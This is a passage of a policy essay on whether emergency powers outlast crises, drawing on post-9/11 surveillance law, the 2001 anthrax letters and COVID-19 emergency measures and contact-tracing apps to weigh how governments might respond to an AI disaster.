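The legal scholar Mark Tushnet argued that emergencies make more things politically possible, and that these new possibilities may be bad. Posner and Vermeule (2004) agreed with the first point but stressed that upheaval can also free a country from a stale status quo. Both are right, so it is hard to predict how a government will respond to a crisis, which is worrying if one of the possible outcomes is permanent.

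The stronger reply to Posner and Vermeule is that the National Emergencies Act supplies the mechanism they asked for. A power that one person can renew, and that only two-thirds of both houses can take away against that person's wishes, will tend to last. They could answer that this is true of any power Congress delegates to the president, in a crisis or not. But legislatures are most inclined to delegate in a hurry during crises. Their objection does refute the idea that all crisis powers persist, since rationing ended and several American states cut back their governors' emergency powers after COVID-19. The first path requires only that the particular powers a government would take over AI are of the kind that persist.

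### What carries over to AI

Controls on AI could be easier to enforce than wartime price controls and less visible to voters. In both respects they resemble tax withholding, which outlasted the war. A government that fixes prices has to watch millions of sellers and deal with black markets that appear at once, and every shopper has a reason to want the rules gone. Controls on the most capable AI could fall on a few dozen companies and the data centres they use, and most voters would hardly notice a licence for training large models.

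Licensed companies might also come to like emergency controls. AI developers would probably fight the controls at first, and they have the money to do it well. But once a few held licences, the rules would protect them from new competitors, and they would become the kind of clients that, in Higgs's account, keep an agency alive.

The rules would be much harder to keep if they had to cover models already in circulation, because enforcing them would be like enforcing price controls, or worse. A government might settle for controlling new releases and large data centres, or it might search private machines and networks for forbidden models, which would be more intrusive and probably less popular.

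Released weights also give a government a reason to keep emergency powers indefinitely. Wars end and epidemics eventually fade, but nobody can announce that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Trump renewed the 2001 emergency in September 2026 on the grounds that the terrorist threat continues, and a government could truthfully say the same about a downloadable model every year. Better defences could shrink the threat, but officials would have to decide that it had shrunk enough, and few would want to be responsible for the next disaster.

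Rivalry between states could have the same effect. The Mises Wire article describes a 2025 symposium on Higgs's work, where one contribution applied the ratchet to US-China relations. In that account, each country's expansion creates a crisis for the other, so neither finds a good time to retreat. If each government treated the other's AI programme as an emergency, both could justify their own powers indefinitely.

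AI may also make emergency powers cheaper to keep. Wartime controls required inspectors, whose wages gave governments one reason to end the controls. If AI systems could read company records, monitor data centres and pick out suspicious network traffic, a government would save little by ending the controls. It would also depend less on officials who might refuse to enforce them. This is a conjecture, and journalists, lawyers and opposition parties could also use AI to find abuses.

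Control over AI would be unusually hard to keep in one respect. As the computation needed for a given capability falls, smaller data centres can produce it, so a rule that covers only the largest training runs would miss it within a few years. Ordinary laws stay in force if no one changes them, but a government that wanted to keep control of a dangerous AI capability would have to keep extending its rules to smaller companies and cheaper machines. Each extension would give opponents a new chance to block it.

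Many places already have the legal tools for a first response. The Cato Institute points out that many American state laws, written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares a disaster can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. How long these powers lasted would depend on details such as whether the declaration expires by itself and who has to vote to extend it. Few legislators had AI in mind when they wrote these rules.

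## Security powers after 9/11 and the anthrax letters

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, Congress gave sunset clauses to some of the government's new security powers but not others. A power with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Two surveillance powers with sunset clauses have since lapsed, while the authorization for war and the Department of Homeland Security, which had none, have lasted for more than two decades. This is some evidence that sunset clauses work, though Congress may have put them on the powers it already distrusted, and the government is still using one of the lapsed powers.

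### Section 215 and the phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which George W. Bush signed on October 26, 2001, amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Under FISA, a court that sits in secret approves spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Before the Patriot Act, the FBI could ask this court to order only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms, to hand over records. Section 215 let the FBI seek "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard for obtaining an order (Liu 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

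In late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting phone records in bulk on the president's authority alone, which Bush renewed every 30 to 45 days. The court first approved the collection under Section 215 in May 2006, and it is the best-known use of that section. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, described the programme to a House committee. Phone companies handed over nearly all their call records every day, including the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. An analyst could search for a number once one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The search returned every number in contact with the first, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would return about a million numbers.

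The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress had set up to review counterterrorism measures, had barely started work. According to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the board had no members from the end of January 2008 until August 2012, and Medine took office as chairman five days before the news stories began.

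The board had access to classified documents and briefings, but it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise it mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. The board recommended ending it, though two of the five members disagreed.

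The board also concluded that Section 215 had never authorized the programme, because the law covered records relevant to an FBI investigation and the NSA was collecting almost everyone's records. It rejected the argument that Congress had approved the programme by twice extending Section 215 while the programme was running, and said the government should have made its intentions public during the 2006 renewal. A sunset clause makes legislators vote again on a power, but the vote is a weak check if the public doesn't know how the government uses it.

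Once the programme was public, the expiry date gave opponents leverage. Section 215 lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection. Under the Act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected with a particular suspect. This narrower programme also achieved little. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, reports the board's finding that it led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the rules.

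Congress renewed Section 215 and two related powers several times, most recently until March 15, 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). All three lapsed that day. The Justice Department told two senators that, under the sunset provisions, the law on business records had reverted to its wording of October 25, 2001, the day before the Patriot Act became law. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to FISA Expiring on December 15 2019* explains that the government can still use the expired powers in investigations that began before the sunset, or for possible offences that took place before it.

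Section 215 is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that crisis powers never fully retreat, although the retreat took more than eighteen years. The government may also have lost less access to information than the law suggests, because agencies can legally buy people's personal data from brokers without a warrant (Mother Jones, *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*, 2026).

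### Section 702 and a lapse that changed little

Section 702 of FISA also grew out of surveillance that began outside the law. After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration intercepted communications between people abroad and people in the United States when it believed one of them was linked to terrorism. It did so without the FISA court until the programme became public in 2005. The court approved a version in January 2007, but in May it required its own approval for each target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed a 180-day stopgap law. Section 702 followed in July 2008.

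According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the court approved procedures for up to a year, and the agencies then chose their own targets, who had to be foreigners abroad. The agencies also collected Americans' messages with those targets, and the FBI could search the database for Americans by name, usually without a warrant.

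Congress set a new expiry date each time it renewed Section 702, and it used the renewals both to limit and to expand the power. In 2024 it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened the rules on FBI searches. It also added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and widened the range of companies the government could compel to help. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in the year to November 2023 to about 5,500 in the following year, according to Lawfare, a legal website. Officials told the Justice Department's inspector general that the burden of getting approval was one possible cause. But the Brennan Center notes that the FBI also had a filtering tool that ran uncounted searches, so the true fall was probably smaller.

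In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years, and a further short extension followed. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House failed to extend it again on June 11, 2026. Section 702 expired the next day, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted. It was the first time the authority had expired since Congress passed it.

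Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders, and the government's instructions to companies under them, remain valid until they expire. The court approved the latest set on March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. Yahoo challenged a similar rule in 2008 by refusing to comply after the stopgap law lapsed, and the court ruled against it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

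Nobody yet knows whether the government would manage without Section 702. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. If Congress does nothing by March 2027, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to identify the likely gaps and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill them. Such an order would return part of the surveillance to presidential authority, where it began in 2001.

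The legislative fight is about who will control Congress when it votes on renewal. Clayton and other officials asked for a renewal before the new Democratic majority takes over in January 2027, because they expect that majority to demand warrants for searches about Americans. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports renewal, thinks it can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Reform groups object that if that were the annual defence bill, members would get no separate vote on warrants. A sunset clause gives opponents much less leverage if supporters can attach the renewal to a bill that Congress is unwilling to reject.

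### War powers and a new department

Three days after the attacks, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force, with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate. It is about sixty words long and lets the president use force against whoever he determines planned, carried out or aided the attacks, or sheltered those who did. It names no enemy or country and has no end date. By 2016, presidents had cited it for operations in more than a dozen countries. They also used it against Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and didn't exist under that name in 2001.

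American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, but the 2001 authorization stayed in force. Congress kept it even in December 2025, when it repealed the separate authorizations for the two wars against Iraq, the second of them 22 years after the fall of the government it was aimed at. Legislators can evidently repeal a war power that nobody needs, but they are more reluctant when the enemy is a loosely defined movement that might attack again.

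The Department of Homeland Security is a lasting institution that doesn't need renewal. Congress created it in November 2002 by combining 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees, and it now has roughly 250,000. Most of those jobs did not result from the attacks, since customs officers and the Coast Guard existed long before. But the attacks did lead Congress to make airport screening a federal job and the government to move immigration enforcement into a security department. In 2011, officials dropped two of the department's early measures, its colour-coded terrorism alerts and the requirement that men from a list of mostly Muslim countries register.

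One of the department's programmes did have a sunset clause. From 2007 its inspectors checked whether terrorists could steal or blow up the chemicals at high-risk plants. Their authority lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it, even though the chemical industry supported the programme. A sunset clause can end a useful safety rule as easily as an abusive power, particularly when a single senator can hold up a renewal.

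### The anthrax letters

One week after the September 11 attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations. Letters to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, followed in October. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. Two of the dead were postal workers in Washington, where sorting machines had forced spores out of sealed envelopes. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for around two months, and some postal buildings stayed closed for years.

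The letters included the words "Allah is great", and some officials and journalists suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell held up a small vial at the United Nations to show how little anthrax had shut down the Senate. He used the letters in his case for disarming Iraq, though he didn't say Iraq had sent them. In 2010, the FBI formally concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked for the US Army.

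Congress tightened the law on dangerous pathogens within months of the letters. Federal rules had previously applied mainly to laboratories that shipped listed pathogens to one another, so the government had no complete record of who held anthrax. The Patriot Act made it a crime to possess such pathogens without a peaceful purpose. A June 2002 bioterrorism law requires every institution that holds a listed pathogen to register, secure the pathogen and submit its staff to FBI checks. These rules have no sunset clause and remain in force.

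Spending on biodefence grew even faster. The National Institutes of Health increased its annual biodefence spending from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion within a few years. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological attack. The money had some benefits, such as helping to pay for a smallpox vaccine that doctors later used against mpox. But it also paid for many more laboratories and scientists to work with the pathogens that the new rules were meant to control.

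### The attribution

The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, and the government later settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. The FBI's eventual case relied partly on genetics. The spores in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, and a small proportion carried mutations that made the batch distinctive. Investigators collected more than 1,000 Ames samples from laboratories in the United States and abroad and tested them for four of these mutations. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

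Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, was responsible for the flask. According to the Justice Department's summary of the investigation (2010), he worked alone at night in the laboratory shortly before each mailing and later gave investigators a misleading sample. More than a hundred other people had access to the flask or its contents, but investigators said they had ruled them all out. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

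In February 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the laboratory work and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the origin of the spores. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The spores also hadn't come straight from the flask, and someone must have grown at least one more batch. The committee didn't assess whether Ivins was guilty, and much of the case against him was not scientific. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the FBI did not know enough about how readily the mutations arose.

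The doubts about Ivins's guilt do not matter much for the second path, because the spores very probably descended from a legitimate laboratory's stock even if the FBI accused the wrong man. Investigators found the Ames strain in fewer than two dozen laboratories, most of them connected with government research, and no theft or break-in is known.

The Justice Department gave a more troubling account of the motive, saying that Ivins's vaccine programme was failing and that the attacks had revived it. If that account is right, the prospect of an emergency response was part of the reason for the attacks. Someone who stands to gain from emergency measures may therefore have a reason to cause the emergency, a possibility that the usual account of the first path leaves out because it treats the catastrophe and the government's reaction as separate events with different people behind them.

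### More laboratories and more people with access

Scientists handle anthrax and other dangerous airborne microbes in biosafety level 3 laboratories, and the deadliest viruses, such as Ebola, in level 4 laboratories. In 2007 Keith Rhodes of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress that a major proliferation of both kinds was under way. The United States had five level 4 laboratories before 2001 and 15 by 2007, counting at least one still being planned. A 2009 GAO report found that the number of level 3 laboratories registered to work with listed pathogens rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

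The auditors' main complaint was that many agencies had paid for laboratories to meet their own needs, but none was responsible for counting them, deciding how many the country needed or assessing their combined risk. The GAO reasoned that every such laboratory carries some risk, so the overall risk grows with their number, and that new laboratories with inexperienced staff are probably the most dangerous. Its examples of what can go wrong included the accusation against Ivins.

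By late 2008 nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle the listed pathogens, according to *World at Risk*, the report of a commission Congress set up on weapons of mass destruction. There is no reliable figure for 2001 because possession was not registered then. Some of the apparent growth may therefore be due to better counting. The number of registered institutions has since fallen from around 400 to fewer than 250.

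The total risk of misuse is the number of people with access multiplied by the average risk each one poses. If the number tripled but better vetting cut the average risk by two-thirds, the total would stay the same. Vetting did improve, but the Ivins case shows its limits. A panel of mainly medical experts that reviewed his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, had the army known of it. The government introduced stricter checks on people who work with the most dangerous pathogens only after the FBI accused him.

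Biodefence work also spread anthrax by accident. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. Over more than a decade, the anthrax had reached nearly 200 laboratories, many of which were working on ways to detect an attack. No one is known to have fallen ill. Pathogens had reached more places even though formal controls on them had become much tighter.

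### How far the comparison with AI holds

The response to the anthrax letters was probably so strong largely because of their timing. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon poisoned salad bars with salmonella and made about 750 people ill, far more than the letters did, yet Congress passed no comparable law. By October 2001, the country was already at war and expected further attacks. A small AI disaster might produce a modest response in quiet times and a drastic one during a confrontation with China.

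The September 11 attackers were foreign, which made it easier for legislators to grant powers that seemed aimed at foreigners. A disaster involving a widely copied model might have a domestic culprit and an American developer with lobbyists and customers. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a government could easily present an attack using one of them as a foreign threat, even if the attacker lived in the United States.

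Pathogens are easier to regulate than released weights. Anthrax multiplies too, but growing it requires a culture, equipment and some skill, and the 2002 rules could reach most legitimate holders because they were only a few hundred institutions. Investigators could compare the spores from the letters with known stocks. There is no register of who has downloaded a model, and every copy is identical, so even a perfect match would not identify the user. Registration would work better for closed models, whose developers know who has access to the weights.

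After an AI disaster, governments would probably spend heavily on defence, and the researchers they funded would want access to the most dangerous models. Scientists who study how anthrax behaves need the organism in their own laboratory, but AI researchers could work through programmes like OpenAI's and Anthropic's for verified defenders, without receiving the weights. A government that handed out copies of the weights instead would repeat the mistake the auditors described.

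## Emergency powers and digital surveillance after COVID-19

The effects of emergency powers are usually hard to isolate because governments declare emergencies in countries already in trouble. COVID-19 partly avoids this problem because the virus reached nearly every country within a few months and no government chose when. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) compares the first wave to a natural experiment. The comparison is imperfect because governments copied one another and almost no country escaped the virus, but no other emergency comes as close. Most governments gave up their formal emergency powers within about three years, though some kept other legal powers that served the same purpose. In several countries, police gained access to data collected for public health.

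### Who declared an emergency

By May 10, 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. Later counts vary, probably because researchers define an emergency differently. In *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022), International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy, found that 59% of 166 countries had declared one. Page and DeBlock (2023), of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, counted 112 countries.

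Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether public health or political advantage better explained emergency declarations. They scored each constitution on the extra power an emergency gives the executive, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. Governments that stood to gain more power were more likely to declare an emergency, in both democracies and autocracies. The number of hospital beds made no clear difference. Governments with more recorded infections were also more likely to declare one, so their conclusion that the epidemic's severity was irrelevant goes too far.

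A government can also act without declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79% declared one. Where leaders had strong decree powers, 41% or 60% did, depending on how much additional power the constitution offered in an emergency. Turkey relied on a 90-year-old public health law instead, while using the pandemic as an excuse to repress opponents. International IDEA found that most of the countries where civil liberties declined furthest had not declared an emergency, so counting declarations misses many of the worst cases.

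### How governments used their powers

In *Pandemic backsliding* (2021), Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues measured what governments did, whether or not they had declared an emergency. They work with V-Dem, a Swedish-based project that rates democracies. Their index scores 144 countries from 0 to 1 by adding up ratings for seven kinds of violation, including emergency measures with no end date, limits on the legislature, discrimination, official disinformation and restrictions on the media. A lockdown counted as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced.

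Between March and December 2020, only 14 countries had no violations, and the average country's worst score was 0.20. Fifty-one countries imposed measures without a time limit. Violations had no clear relationship with reported deaths, though governments that restrict journalists may also underreport deaths.

Countries that were less democratic before the pandemic tended to have worse violations during it. The rank correlation between a country's democracy score in 2019 and its violations was −0.55, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because for some media questions the coders could not separate pandemic restrictions from older ones. A country that already censored its press therefore got a worse score even if the pandemic changed little.

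Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) extended the data to June 2021 and found that major violators had fallen from 37 to 19, while countries with no violations had doubled to 34. Courts sometimes helped curb violations. In Lesotho, the prime minister shut parliament in March 2020, and the High Court ruled the next month that he had acted illegally. Parliament returned, and the country's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. But in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three court rulings against him over arbitrary detentions, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved.

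In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that democracies were substantially more likely than autocracies to violate their own constitutions in pandemic emergencies. Bjørnskov and colleagues had found the opposite in earlier emergencies. Surprisingly, countries with better rule of law were also more likely to act unlawfully. Perhaps a strict constitution gives a government more rules to break, while an autocrat whose constitution allows nearly anything can easily stay within it. But countries whose constitutions had more permissive emergency provisions also broke the law more often, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

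Notification requirements may have restrained some governments. Under the main international treaty on civil rights, states must notify the United Nations when they suspend certain rights in an emergency. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that, among countries where democracy was declining, those that gave notice were less likely to adopt abusive and discriminatory policies than those that did not. But a government that plans abuses may choose not to give notice, so the notice itself may have had little effect.

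### How many powers remained

The main cross-country datasets end too early to show clearly whether emergency powers outlasted the global health emergency. Kolvani and colleagues' data end in June 2021 and International IDEA's report in March 2022, but the World Health Organization kept its global emergency in force until May 2023. By March 2022, a fifth of countries had kept their first emergency in force since declaring it, and another 44% had reintroduced one. These appear to be shares of the countries that had declared an emergency, since they add up to more than the 59% of all countries that had done so. International IDEA also found that by the Omicron wave of late 2021 and early 2022, the use of emergency powers no longer tracked case numbers.

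Most emergency declarations and a large majority of special COVID laws had expiry terms, according to Lex-Atlas' *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023), which covers about 48 jurisdictions. The periods ranged from 15 days in Portugal to six months in Finland, and Brazil tied its declaration to the World Health Organization's. People could challenge health measures in court in every jurisdiction covered except China, Ethiopia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Tunisia.

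A long series of extensions can reflect regular legislative review. Portugal's parliament extended its emergency repeatedly because it would approve only 15 days at a time. It debated each extension and eventually let the emergency lapse. A country that declared one emergency with no end date would have had no extensions. ICNL recorded at least 189 extensions of pandemic measures in Africa and only 67 steps to ease them, which may suggest that governments were holding on to emergency powers, but the count alone doesn't establish it.

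Hungary's COVID-19 emergency formally ended in 2022, but the government continued to rule by decree. Parliament had first given Viktor Orbán's government that power in March 2020, with no time limit. The government gave it up in June, but declared a new emergency in November and kept it going until the spring of 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify an emergency. The government declared one at once and went on ruling by decree for years.

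Laws against false information may also outlast emergencies. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) warns that officials in Azerbaijan, Belarus, Bulgaria, Hungary, Russia, Serbia and Turkey could continue to suppress dissent with speech restrictions ostensibly adopted to fight pandemic misinformation. Governments can keep such laws in place with little effort or expense, unlike curfews.

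The larger fears about democracy mostly proved wrong, at least in established democracies. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, courts and parliaments in many democracies weakened their governments' emergency measures, and courts sometimes struck down useful quarantine and testing rules.

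### Singapore's broken promise

The persistence of emergency measures is easier to see in digital contact tracing than in emergency declarations, because one can follow what happened to the data. Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged coded signals over Bluetooth, and each phone stored its record of nearby phones for 25 days. If someone tested positive, the health ministry collected that person's record and decoded it to find their contacts. The government later handed out small tokens that did the same job for people without a suitable phone.

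The minister in charge said in June 2020 that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure law, and that they had already done so in a murder case. By then nearly 80% of residents had the app or a token. The minister who had given the assurance said he had not thought of the criminal procedure law at the time. That is quite plausible, and nobody needed to plan the change of use, because a general police power already covered any data the state could obtain.

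After public anger over police access to contact-tracing data, Singapore's parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited this access to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, rather than banning it. Two years later, when the contact-tracing app was no longer needed, the government stopped collecting the data and said it had deleted everything except records from a murder case. It kept people's registration details so that it could restart the system in another epidemic.

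Police in Western Australia also obtained records from the state's check-in app for criminal investigations, and the state parliament banned the practice in June 2021.

### China's health codes and the Henan depositors

China's health codes gave people a green, yellow or red mark on their phones, based on their travel, test results and contacts. Hangzhou introduced one in February 2020 with a company linked to Alibaba, and other cities and provinces soon followed. Without a green code, people often couldn't board a train or enter a shop. Local officials controlled the systems and could change a person's colour.

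In April 2022 several small banks in Henan province froze customers' deposits. When customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June to demand their money, many found that their health codes had turned red although they had no known exposure to the virus. Some who were elsewhere in China got a red code after scanning one of the city's QR codes. The city's disciplinary body later reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five officials.

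The punishments show that this use of the codes embarrassed the authorities, and it was probably not national policy. But the abuse took little effort, because officials needed only a list of names and access to an existing system that guards at every station already enforced. The public learned of the scheme because so many people's codes turned red at the same time. If officials had targeted a single activist, the abuse would have been much harder to prove.

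China dropped most of its COVID controls in December 2022 and shut down the national app that tracked people's travel. The phone companies behind it promised to delete the data. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi announced that it had destroyed more than a billion pieces of personal data from the pandemic. Other cities merged their health codes into general apps for public services. Outsiders can't check what the authorities deleted, and cities that stopped assigning health-code colours may still have the linked databases used to produce them.

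### Israel's security service

Israel used its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, to trace contacts without asking anyone to install anything. The agency had been collecting phone location records for nearly two decades to fight terrorism. In March 2020, without waiting for parliament's approval, the government used emergency regulations to authorise the agency to find people who had been close to an infected person.

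The Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the government could not continue on that basis and had to seek a proper law. Parliament passed one in July. In March 2021, with much of the population vaccinated, the court restricted the tracking to infected people who did not cooperate with human contact tracers. The government briefly brought back wider tracking when the Omicron variant appeared that November, then dropped it after a few days.

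The Shin Bet's use of phone records to trace COVID-19 contacts worked badly. In October 2020 Israel's state comptroller reported that about 3.5% of the people the agency had sent into quarantine were infected, compared with about 24% of those found by human tracers. Phone records can show that two people were in the same building, but not whether they were in the same room.

In May 2021, during unrest at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, Palestinians received text messages saying that Israeli intelligence had identified them as having taken part in violence. The Shin Bet had used phone tracking to choose the recipients, some of whom said they had only been nearby. The agency's power to track phones this way predated the pandemic, and it remained in place when the courts limited the temporary use of tracking for contact tracing.

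### Data that stayed on the phone

Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, released their own system for contact tracing in May 2020. Each phone generated a random key every day and used it to produce codes that changed every 10 to 20 minutes. It broadcast these codes over Bluetooth and stored the ones it received from phones nearby. People who tested positive could choose to upload their recent daily keys to a health agency's server. Other phones then downloaded the keys, recreated the codes and checked them against the ones they had stored.

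The server therefore held the random keys of infected people but no record of whom they had met. Police could have seized it and learned almost nothing. The companies also barred health agencies from collecting location data through apps that used the system. In 2021 researchers found that Android phones wrote some of the codes to a log that certain preinstalled apps could read, and Google had to fix the flaw.

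Germany had both kinds of system at the same time. Its official warning app used the Apple and Google design and held no list of a restaurant's visitors that police could obtain. Many restaurants also used Luca, a private check-in app whose visitor data health offices could unlock. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. The local health office pretended there had been an infection so that Luca would release the visitors' details, and the police contacted 21 possible witnesses. German law prohibited this use of the data, and the prosecutors later apologised.

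This system kept health officials from seeing where infections clustered. Even so, epidemiologists led by Chris Wymant estimated that the app in England and Wales, which used the system, prevented between 280,000 and 600,000 infections in late 2020. Health agencies had shut down most of these apps by 2023, and there was little data left to delete.

Apple and Google, rather than legislators, had made this choice for most of the world. Britain first tried an app that sent contact records to a central server, but it could not reliably detect iPhones because Apple restricted what apps could do in the background. France asked Apple to relax the restriction, and Apple refused. Britain abandoned its design in June 2020. People who value privacy may approve of the outcome, but it depended on a company powerful enough to overrule two elected governments, and another company with that power might use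 it for a purpose other than protecting privacy.

### How four American states cut back their governors' powers

American governors closed businesses and ordered residents to stay at home, mostly under old emergency laws. Within about a year, judges, voters and legislators in several states had reduced those powers.

| State | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Supreme Court, October 2020; legislature, July 2021 | The court struck down a 1945 law that let governors extend emergencies indefinitely, and legislators then repealed it |
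| Kentucky | Legislature, February 2021, over the governor's veto | Many emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless legislators extend them |
| Ohio | Legislature, March 2021, over the governor's veto | Emergencies lapse after 90 days unless legislators extend them, and legislators can end one after 30 days |
| Pennsylvania | Voters, May 2021 | Emergencies lapse after 21 days unless legislators extend them, and the governor can no longer veto a vote to end one |

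Pennsylvania is the most instructive case because it first had the same weakness as the federal National Emergencies Act, which lets the executive veto a resolution to end an emergency. Legislators voted in June 2020 to end the governor's emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that he could veto their resolution. Once voters had removed the veto, legislators ended the emergency within a month. So the emergency had continued partly because it was hard to end, and not only because of the epidemic.

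The cuts to emergency powers were less complete than they look. Three days after Michigan's court ruled against the governor, her health department reissued many of the same restrictions under a different public health law. In Kentucky, a judge blocked the new limits for months, until the state's supreme court ordered the block lifted in August 2021. Some states also kept emergencies open to receive funding. Kiowa County Press' *COVID-19 emergencies linger throughout U.S. 30 months into pandemic* reports that Connecticut's emergency allowed it to receive an extra $748 million for food assistance.

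The new limits also ended emergencies that many people wanted. Pennsylvania's emergency over opioid deaths, in force since 2018, lapsed in August 2021 when legislative leaders declined to extend it. The Cato Institute supports such limits but regrets that states adopted them after governors had used the powers, which made the changes unnecessarily partisan. In three of the four states, a Republican legislature was fighting a Democratic governor, while in Ohio the governor was also a Republican.

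### What predicted persistence, and what an AI emergency would share

Prior regime type is the best-documented predictor, even allowing for the flaw in the V-Dem index. The outcome of an AI emergency would also depend heavily on which government was responding. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. During the pandemic, Chinese courts could not review even health measures. American courts and legislatures did restrain officials, but their clearest victories were against governors rather than presidents. Regime type can also change during an emergency, as it did in El Salvador, which was a democracy when the pandemic began.

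Requiring legislatures to renew emergency powers helped where legislators were prepared to refuse, as in Portugal. Renewal was a formality in Hungary, where Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats. American legislators were willing to challenge their governors partly because school and business closures had angered so many voters. Controls on AI developers would be far less visible to voters, so legislators would have less to gain from ending them.

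Technical design mattered most in preventing other uses of pandemic data. Police or officials in Singapore, China, Germany and Western Australia used such data for other purposes, but I know of no case in which police obtained a list of someone's contacts from the Apple and Google system. AI controls could in principle take the same approach, for instance with chips that report only that a training run has passed a certain size. But after an attack, investigators would want to know who had asked a model for what. Developers of closed models already hold many of those records, so a government could demand them without building a new surveillance system. For downloaded models, it would have to monitor private computers.

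A deliberate attack would probably put security agencies in charge instead of health ministries. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that governments were more likely to declare unlawful emergencies after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Security agencies also work in secret and already have their own surveillance tools, as the Shin Bet did. The American states' experience is likely to be too optimistic a guide to such an emergency, because residents of Michigan and Pennsylvania knew exactly which orders they wanted to end.

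## Whether a mid-sized AI disaster would bring good rules or overreaction

The first path depends on governments responding to an AI catastrophe with emergency powers. They might instead pass sensible rules, or do very little. Disasters in other industries have led to all three outcomes, and the number of deaths has poorly predicted which one followed. It mattered more whether people agreed on the cause and whose proposals were ready at the time.

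### What counts as a warning shot

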